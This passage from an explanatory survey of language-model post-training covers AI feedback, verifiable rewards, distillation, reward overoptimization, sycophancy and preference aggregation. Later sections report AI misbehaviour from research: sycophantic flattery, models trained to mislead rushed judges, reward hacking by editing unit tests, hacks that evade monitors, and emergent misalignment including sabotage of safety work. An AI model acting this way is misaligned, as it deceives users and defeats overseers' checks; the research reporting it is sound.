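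PaLM 2 was much larger than the policy it was labelling for, so some of the benefit could have come from transferring the larger model's abilities to the smaller one. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the summarising experiment with a labelling model the same size as the policy. Raters still preferred the trained policy's summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time.

Results with other models were less encouraging. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examined the common practice of using GPT-3.5 to write the demonstrations for SFT and the stronger GPT-4 to supply the comparisons. When GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations too, SFT alone did better than the whole AI feedback pipeline. Much of the apparent benefit of learning from comparisons therefore came from access to GPT-4. This objection applies to a good deal of published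 work, though not to Lee and colleagues' same-size experiment.

AI feedback spread anyway, particularly among researchers who could not afford human raters. The best of the 14 preference datasets that Ivison and colleagues compared was a synthetic one in which GPT-4 had scored replies separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. AI labelling still depends on people, because someone has to write the principles or the labelling prompt, and the labelling model has usually learned from human preferences itself.

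### Training on a written specification

In Constitutional AI, the principles influence the labels, but the policy never has to learn their text. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) teaches the policy the text of the rules so that it can reason about them before it answers. The method was designed for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before replying.

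The researchers start with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. They give it a prompt and the relevant part of OpenAI's safety specification, and it writes a chain of thought that discusses the rules, followed by a reply. A second model, which also has the specification, scores these outputs, and the researchers keep the ones that score well. They then delete the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the prompts, chains of thought and replies. To reproduce a chain of thought that refers to a rule, the model has to recall the rule from memory.

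The scoring model then supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. The researchers hide the chain of thought from it at this stage to avoid training the policy to write reasoning that merely looks good. No person writes example answers or compares replies at any point. The researchers found that the method made OpenAI's models both harder to trick into harmful answers and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Because those two aims usually conflict, improving both is more impressive than improving only one.

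Developers now publish the documents they train towards. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec organises its guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A written document has an advantage over a set of comparisons because outsiders can read it and object to it. But two people can interpret the same principle differently, and training depends on how the scoring model applies it.

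### Automatic checks in place of the reward model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check:

r(x, y) = 1 if y passes the check, and 0 otherwise.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as running code against unit tests. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) coined the name in *Tulu 3* and applied the method to school and competition mathematics and to instructions with a checkable condition, such as a minimum number of words.

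Suppose the policy tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives each correct attempt an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Everything in the two correct attempts becomes more likely, including useful steps such as checking the result by another route. Nobody has to demonstrate those steps or even know what they are. Problems that the policy always or never solves contribute nothing, so developers need many problems that it solves only some of the time.

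*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to over 70%. DeepSeek avoided using a learned reward model for the reasoning tasks because models tend to exploit its errors during long training runs.

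Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches new skills or only makes existing ones more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models solved more when each had enough attempts. This fits the idea that training redistributes probability among replies the model could already give. But in *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for far longer and found that it solved some problems its base model failed to solve in any number of attempts. Both experiments used much less training than the largest runs of 2026, so neither shows whether those runs teach new skills.

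### What automatic checks leave out

An automatic check works when the task has a definite answer and the check is both practical to run millions of times and hard to pass without doing the task. Mathematics and code come close to meeting all three conditions, although a program can pass weak unit tests by recognising the test inputs. Tone and judgement meet none of them, and no program can determine, for example, whether a condolence letter is tactful.

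Honesty is an awkward intermediate case, because facts can be checked but the simplest reward gives the wrong incentive. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The policy therefore learns always to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about standard tests in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a wrong answer instead costs c points, guessing pays only when the chance p of being right satisfies

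p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c).

With c = 3, the policy should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. This helps with questions that have a known answer, but it can't teach a model to be candid about its motives or its work.

A model can also become more accurate while becoming less candid. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is more accurate overall than its predecessor but states false facts slightly more often. It also reports a surprising number of cases where the model answered confidently despite being unsure. Anthropic's summary doesn't attribute these results to any part of the training, so they don't show that automatic checks caused the problem.

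For the full R1 model, DeepSeek kept the automatic checks for reasoning tasks and scored responses to general requests with reward models trained on preferences about helpfulness and safety. The last reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400 because it found that the policy began to exploit them if they ran for longer.

A newer compromise is to break a vague judgement into a list of specific questions, called a *rubric*, and have a language model answer them. A rubric for a medical question might ask whether the reply recommends urgent care for chest pain and whether it avoids naming a dose. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this worked better in medicine than asking a model for one overall score. Rubrics make more tasks look checkable, but a model still applies them, so the method is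 closer to RLAIF than to running a unit test.

### From one pipeline to many specialists

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how developers have combined these parts. Several of the recipes use *rejection sampling*, which means generating many replies, keeping the highest-scoring ones and fine-tuning the model on them.

| Model | Date | Training after the base model |
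|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | SFT, reward model, PPO |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | SFT, then repeated rounds of rejection sampling and PPO, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | SFT, reinforcement learning on reasoning, rejection sampling and SFT, final reinforcement learning |
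| MiMo Flash v2 | January 2026 | SFT, about six specialist models, distillation into one model |

Meta trained Llama 3 without online reinforcement learning and used the reward model only to select replies for fine-tuning. It repeated the process six times, starting each round from the best models so far, so the training data still resembled the current policy's output to some extent. This may be why a method that does worse in single-round comparisons was good enough for a leading open model.

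The recipe that Xiaomi introduced with MiMo Flash v2 is called *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. The developer first trains separate specialists, for example in mathematics, programming and using software tools. A general model, the student, then writes its own replies, and at every token training moves its probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. The loss for a reply is

Σ_t KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher),

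where both distributions are over the next token, given the prompt and what the student has written so far.

Suppose the student assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two possible next tokens, while the teacher assigns them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51 nats, and training reduces it by raising the student's probability for the first token. The student gets a correction like this at every token, whereas a reward model or an automatic check gives one number for the whole reply. Because the student wrote the text, the corrections apply to its own mistakes.

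Distillation is mathematically close to RLHF, which also amounts to minimising a divergence, KL(π ‖ π*), from the best policy π*. The probabilities of π* cannot be computed in practice, so RLHF relies on trial and error. In distillation, the target is an existing model whose probabilities are available at every token, and the trial and error took place earlier, when the specialists were trained.

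Lambert and Timbers give several reasons for the change. Training on mathematics, code and software tasks in a single reinforcement learning run eventually improves one ability at the expense of another. Separate teams can train specialist models in parallel, which matters when hundreds of people work on one model. Researchers had also become much better at on-policy distillation. DeepSeek used six specialists for V3.2 in December 2025 and more than ten for V4 the following April. Nvidia repeated the whole distillation twice for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

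Some developers use other methods. Microsoft also trained specialists for MAI-Thinking-1, but combined them by fine-tuning on their written solutions, then ran more reinforcement learning. GLM-5 goes through reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for acting as an agent, then for general use. Lambert and Timbers found no mention of multi-teacher distillation for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot trained with SFT followed by reinforcement learning on text and images together.

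### How much computing goes into reinforcement learning

The training that turned the base model into InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) gives figures for three later models in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
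|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 times |

The pretraining figure for Inkling 2 Small is Lambert's estimate, because its developer, Thinking Machines, published the duration but not the number of processors. GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the computation, because processors spend much of a reinforcement learning run generating text, which uses them inefficiently. But these problems are too small to explain why reinforcement learning went from taking a twentieth of the pretraining time to taking longer than pretraining.

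The lecture also includes estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI, combined, divide their computing. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, the share used for pretraining falls from 67% to 7%, while the share used for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are projections.

Little of this growth appears to be RLHF. Lambert describes current large runs as training agents in about a million *environments*, which are simulated settings with a task to complete, such as repairing a piece of software. Beam's run involved more than 100 million attempts. Lambert doesn't break down the computing by type of reward, but tasks like these mostly suit automatic checks, and the success of such checks in DeepSeek-R1 started the expansion. In the same lecture, Lambert says that examples of step-by-step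 reasoning now enter training before SFT, and that it is unclear whether anyone still has a true base model, meaning one that has seen almost no such examples.

### What the largest developers disclose

The companies with the most widely used models reveal much less than the open projects do. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, the section on training mentions reinforcement learning but not human feedback, DPO or a reward model. According to that section, the model learns to think before answering, which allows it to follow OpenAI's policies. A later section adds that OpenAI teaches the Model Spec through many varied examples, and that training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks. This resembles deliberative alignment, though OpenAI doesn't use that name there. Lambert lists the latest GPT models among those trained with multi-teacher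 distillation, which the card's training section doesn't mention either.

In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that the model went through post-training and fine-tuning aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, but names no method. The next paragraph says that Anthropic engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". So people still choose between outputs for Anthropic, but the card doesn't specify how many choices they make or whether those choices train a reward model. Anthropic was more specific in its 2025 card for Claude 4, which listed human feedback and Constitutional AI among its techniques. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences between its training section and those of earlier cards.

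Google gave a fuller account in its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5. It listed SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning as the stages of post-training, and described rewards from automatic checks and from models that grade replies. This is the classic sequence with extra sources of reward, but Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5, so the report is only weak evidence of current practice.

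### In what sense RLHF is still standard

The 2022 version of RLHF, which combined human comparisons, one reward model and PPO, is no longer standard. None of the 2026 recipes that Lambert and Timbers describe uses it, and by 2024 leading open models were already being trained without several of its parts.

Preference learning is still a standard component of training, and Lambert lists it beside SFT and RLVR in December 2026. The category is broad, including both DPO, which has no separate reward model, and training on preferences from an AI labeller. In the specialist recipes, preference training can also be applied to one of the teachers and reach the final model only through distillation. A researcher who compares a new method with "RLHF" could therefore mean any of several quite different procedures.

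People choose between outputs for Anthropic, write the specifications and rubrics that scoring models apply, and have supplied many of the judgements those models learned from. Their contribution is the hardest part to assess, because no developer has published what share of its training signal now comes directly from human comparisons. The recipes suggest that the share is small and that these comparisons matter most for qualities such as tone and tact, where no automatic check exists and a scoring model can only approximate what people would have chosen.

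## When the reward is wrong: overoptimization and rater error

A reward learned from human comparisons can be wrong because the reward model predicts people's choices poorly, because people choose the worse reply, or because different people want different things. Collecting more comparisons mostly improves the reward model's predictions.

### Measuring overoptimization

In the Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues saw the predicted reward rise while the real score collapsed. *Overoptimization* means raising a reward model's score past the point where real quality starts to fall. Measuring it in language models is expensive because there is no equivalent of the game's real score, so people would have to judge large numbers of replies from every stage of training.

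*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, compared 100,000 pairs of replies, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these choices. They then optimised replies against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the replies had really improved.

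They did this with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and returns the one the reward model scores highest. In both cases, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain over the starting policy. The constants come from fitting the curves to the data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α reflects the early gains and β the later losses. This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty.

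With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve is d − 0.25d². Its slope, 1 − 0.5d, reaches zero at d = 2, where the gain is 1 and the KL divergence is 4 nats. The divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak is at n ≈ 150. The curve is quite flat around its peak. Ten samples give 83% of the maximum gain, and 1,000 samples give 95%. The gain falls to zero only at d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples.

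Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start of training, where its slope is infinite. It peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), so a small change in β can move the peak a long way. With α = 1, the peak is at 2.7 if β is 0.5 and at 20 if β is 0.25. Larger proxies had a lower β and about the same α, so policies could train against them for longer before the replies got worse.

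For the gold score to fall, the proxy's mistakes must get worse as the policy moves away from the replies the proxy was trained on. Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the gold score's variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings an average of 0.75 points of gold score, so the gold score still rises.

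If longer replies were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues saw policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to apologies.

### How far the remedies help

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Four passes over the same comparisons did not change the gold score, while one pass over four times as many raised it substantially. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, so nobody can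 yet say precisely how much a given number of comparisons will help.

The KL penalty is part of the standard recipe, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it did no more than stopping training early would have, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model but doesn't raise the best gold score the policy can reach with it.

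Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to calculate that dividing a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd ln k to the final gold score. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up across rounds, but did not test the result. It fits Bai and colleagues' finding that raters preferred a policy trained partly on comparisons of newer replies.

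Developers can also train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores, so that a reply needs a high score from every model. This reduces overoptimization in the gold-model set-up, even when a quarter of the labels are wrong. *PIRA* (2025) describes the protection from such ensembles as partial. One likely reason is that models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, which makes even their lowest score wrong. *PIRA* also covers averaging the weights of several reward models and estimating their uncertainty. It criticizes many of these methods as complex and hard to apply, though it is proposing a simpler competing method.

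Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, in DPO and similar methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but so did a simple quadratic in d. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

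Better raters would not have helped in Gao and colleagues' experiment, because the gold model's choices were correct by definition. AI labelling can help indirectly by making it cheap to compare the policy's latest replies.

### Raters who reward agreement

A reward model that perfectly predicted human raters' choices would also copy their mistakes. One such mistake is favouring replies that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When users questioned its answers with "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%.

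To find out whether human choices encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data using 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive a reply was. They then used a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but people also favoured truthful replies, and no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

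Training can turn a small preference like this into a large change in behaviour. If agreeing with the user raises a reply's chance of being chosen from 50% to 56%, the gap in reward is ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the agreeing reply's relative probability by exp(0.24/0.1), or about 11. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism, in which a reward model learns the rule that agreement is good and training then amplifies it.

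Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a preference for detail, since the bare corrections explained nothing. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access showed a similar pattern and were less reliable on harder misconceptions. More comparisons from the same workers would therefore teach the reward model the same mistakes. The researchers suggest combining several people's judgements or giving raters assistance.

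Reinforcement learning against this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy, while best-of-n sampling reduced others. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so human comparisons could not be the only cause.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

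The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A change to how ChatGPT remembers users may also have contributed. The case therefore doesn't show how much harm the ratings did by themselves.

It does show how such a mistake can get through testing. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and sided with the users. A trial that measures whether users like a model is a poor check on a reward that measures nearly the same thing, and adding more users would not have helped. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each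 release and to let problems with behaviour block a launch even when user trials go well.

### How much sycophancy comes from preference training?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Three tests checked whether the models abandoned correct answers when challenged, shared users' stated opinions, or were too eager to protect users' self-image when giving advice. The table shows by how many percentage points each score changed during preference training.

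| Model | Abandoning correct answers | Sharing opinions | Protecting self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −5.4 | 0.0 | −2.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +3.3 | +2.2 | +4.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | −5.8 | +7.2 | −0.8 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases. Every score after SFT was already at least 92% of its value after preference training. In OLMo 3, sharing opinions increased most after that, during training with automatic checks.

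These results weaken the common claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, but they don't rule out human raters as a cause. The models are small, and all three were trained with DPO or a similar method instead of classic RLHF. Much of their SFT data came from larger models that had already gone through preference training, so they may have inherited some of their sycophancy. In the preference data for all three models, the chosen replies were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the model's internal activations.

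Preference training can spread sycophancy even through comparisons that have nothing to do with it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, trained models on preference data generated by pairs of "teacher" models. With DPO and six similar methods, the ratio between the two teachers' rates of sycophantic agreement strongly predicted the trained model's own rate. Because the data was neutral, more careful raters could not have prevented this by rejecting flattery, and a developer would have to test the teachers for sycophancy instead.

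Agreeing with the user is sometimes the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons and found that the preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Penalising all agreement would therefore make some good replies worse. Raters need to know whether the user is right, which takes time or expertise.

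### Wrong answers that convince people

Agreement is fairly easy to spot if someone looks for it, but it is harder to notice that a model has become better at making wrong answers look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training can produce such a model. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, with a bonus for being right. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

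| Task and reward | Rise in human approval, percentage points | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Judges approved of more outputs after the models were trained, but the models were hardly more accurate. When checking programs, judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they weren't being careless. Most judges made more errors on the trained models' outputs in all three set-ups, so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

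The original question-answering model often undermined its own case, for example by arguing first for one answer and then for the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the judges had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

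The programming result is weaker evidence about RLHF because its reward did not come from a model of human preferences. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train one. They had noticed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward agreed with people's judgements almost as well as people agreed with one another. The question-answering results don't have this limitation, but like the programming result, they come from small models and judges under time pressure.

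When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward, and more comparisons from equally rushed judges would have repeated it. Longer judging times and expert raters should help, but they are expensive. Wen and colleagues list ways AI could assist raters, such as criticising answers, generating test cases or debating in front of a judge, but they tested none of them. They did test a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did no better than chance.

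AI can also help raters judge advice that sounds good now but turns out badly. In *RLHS* (2025), a model simulates what happens after the user follows the advice, and the rater judges the reply after seeing that outcome. These judgements matched users' real interests better than judgements made without it. The method's value in practice depends on how accurate the simulation is.

### One reward for people who disagree

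Even careful raters can want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students.

Suppose these users make up 80% of the total, and they value other content at 1 and grant information at 0. The remaining 20% value grant information at 10 and other content at 0. Grant information has the higher average value, 2 compared with 0.8. But 80% of comparisons favour the other content, so the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and training removes the grant information.

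More data can't fix this. If the information were worth only 2 to the poorer students, its average value would be 0.4 and leaving it out would be right, yet everyone would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if people always choose the reply they value more, no method can reliably rank replies by average value from anonymous comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Disagreement is harmless in some cases, such as when it is just random noise that affects every reply in the same way.

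They also proved that a reward model fitted to such data ranks replies by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its score is 60%. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, so its score is 70%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, whereas majority rule would pick A. If C weren't in the data, the reward model would rank A first too.

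Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 40% and A would win.

The same problem arises when one person judges by different standards at different times. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful reply. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful reply higher for 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness.

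Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply, so that a wide range reveals a conflict. Judging replies by the low end of the range reduced the harmful choices to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The researchers did not train a chatbot with this reward, so its effect on actual replies is unknown.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, start from a more hopeful assumption. In their model, people choose more consistently when they care more, so comparisons carry some information about how strongly people feel. Each person values every reply between 0 and 1 and picks x over y with probability

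σ(s × (value of x − value of y)),

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss and s measures how consistent people are. The *distortion* of a method is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case.

Some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

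(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

With s = 5, this is about 2.5, so a method might achieve only 39% of the possible value. RLHF can do worse. Its distortion is at most the square of this bound, or 6.4, if the policy can move any distance from the reference model, but it can grow exponentially with s if the policy has to stay close.

An example adapted from their proof shows how this happens. Again s is 5, and nearly all the comparisons involve reply C.

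| Reply | Value to 97% of people | Value to 3% of people | Average value | Share of wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

C is clearly the best reply, but suppose the reference model almost never writes it, so the KL limit prevents the policy from producing it often. That leaves A and B. About 71% of people would choose A over B if asked directly, but the reward model's training data contains hardly any comparisons between the two. The reward model scores B higher because B does slightly better against C, so RLHF moves the policy towards B, even though B's average value is less than a sixth of A's.

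The example depends on people comparing replies that the reference model rarely writes. That risk is higher when a developer uses comparisons of other models' replies than it was for InstructGPT, where most comparisons were between replies from supervised models. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared replies are drawn from the reference model. Their pessimism about RLHF is contested, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a response subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

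An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion in their model, with or without a KL limit. It looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other policy within the limit, instead of giving each reply a score. This avoids the mistake with A and B because the policy has to win at least half its comparisons against one that mostly writes A. It still cannot recover information that the comparisons never contained.

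More careful raters don't resolve a disagreement over preferences, and an AI labeller only hides it, because someone still has to decide whose preferences the labelling instructions favour. It would help more to record who made each choice and by what standard, or to let users choose between behaviours. OpenAI came to a similar view after the GPT-4o episode, writing in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT every week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

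## How far the trained behaviour carries over to new situations

Even if every rater chose correctly and the reward model predicted their choices perfectly, training would still reward only what the policy does on the training prompts. Several ways of producing a good reply can earn the same reward on those prompts but lead to different behaviour in new situations.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives two older examples. An agent that earned reward for collecting a coin learned to run to the right through the level instead, and a pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. In both cases, the system's behaviour looked correct on its training data.

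For a language model, one such shortcut is to work out what the *grader* rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model or a set of unit tests. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, such a model behaves like one that follows the developer's intentions.

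### Strategies that earn the same reward

In a hypothetical example, a reasoning model is fixing a program. In 60% of attempts, it reasons about what the user needs and produces a correct fix. In 20%, it reasons about what the grader will check and produces an equally correct fix. The other 20% fail. A correct fix receives a reward of 1 and a failure receives 0.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probabilities of both kinds of success by the same factor, exp(1/β), so the odds between them stay at 3 to 1 however reliable the model becomes.

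Without the penalty, training can widen the gap. In the simplest kind of policy, each option has an adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. A policy gradient step changes option i's score in proportion to

π_i × (r_i − average reward).

The average reward here is 0.8, so a step of size 1 changes the three scores by 0.12, 0.04 and −0.16. The new probabilities are 0.641, 0.197 and 0.162. Grader-focused reasoning becomes slightly rarer even though it always succeeded, because the more common strategy was reinforced more. If grader-focused reasoning had been the more common strategy at the start, the same training would have increased its probability.

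Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls such effects "rich-get-richer dynamics" and emphasises the habits a model has before heavy reinforcement learning begins. Strategies in a real network share weights, so training won't follow this arithmetic exactly. A more accurate grader wouldn't help, since both kinds of success should be rewarded.

### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

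A faulty reward on some tasks can harm a model's behaviour well beyond those tasks. *Reward hacking* means scoring well without doing the task as intended, for example by editing the unit tests that check a program. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of its wider effects, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that the Anthropic team first trained models on factual information about reward hacks, then applied reinforcement learning in environments where hacks would succeed. The models reliably learned to exploit the reward, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting to sabotage safety work.

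Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*. Earlier work had found that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. One explanation is that a base model can imitate many kinds of character, and rewarding one bad habit makes it more likely to imitate characters with that habit, including their other habits.

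The Anthropic team found that the problem was reduced by a form of *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training to do the unwanted thing, so that doing it counts as following instructions. The model is then less likely to misbehave without the instruction. Højmark and colleagues describe the protection as partial, citing later work in which the training still generalised badly.

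A developer could instead penalise hacks that an automated monitor detects, but this can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, confine what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, then delete those parameters after training. This could also prevent hacks the monitor missed, though they tested it only with small models and simple monitors.

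### Testing whose preferences a model follows

To detect reward-seeking, a researcher has to separate what the grader rewards from what people want. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with four checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training.

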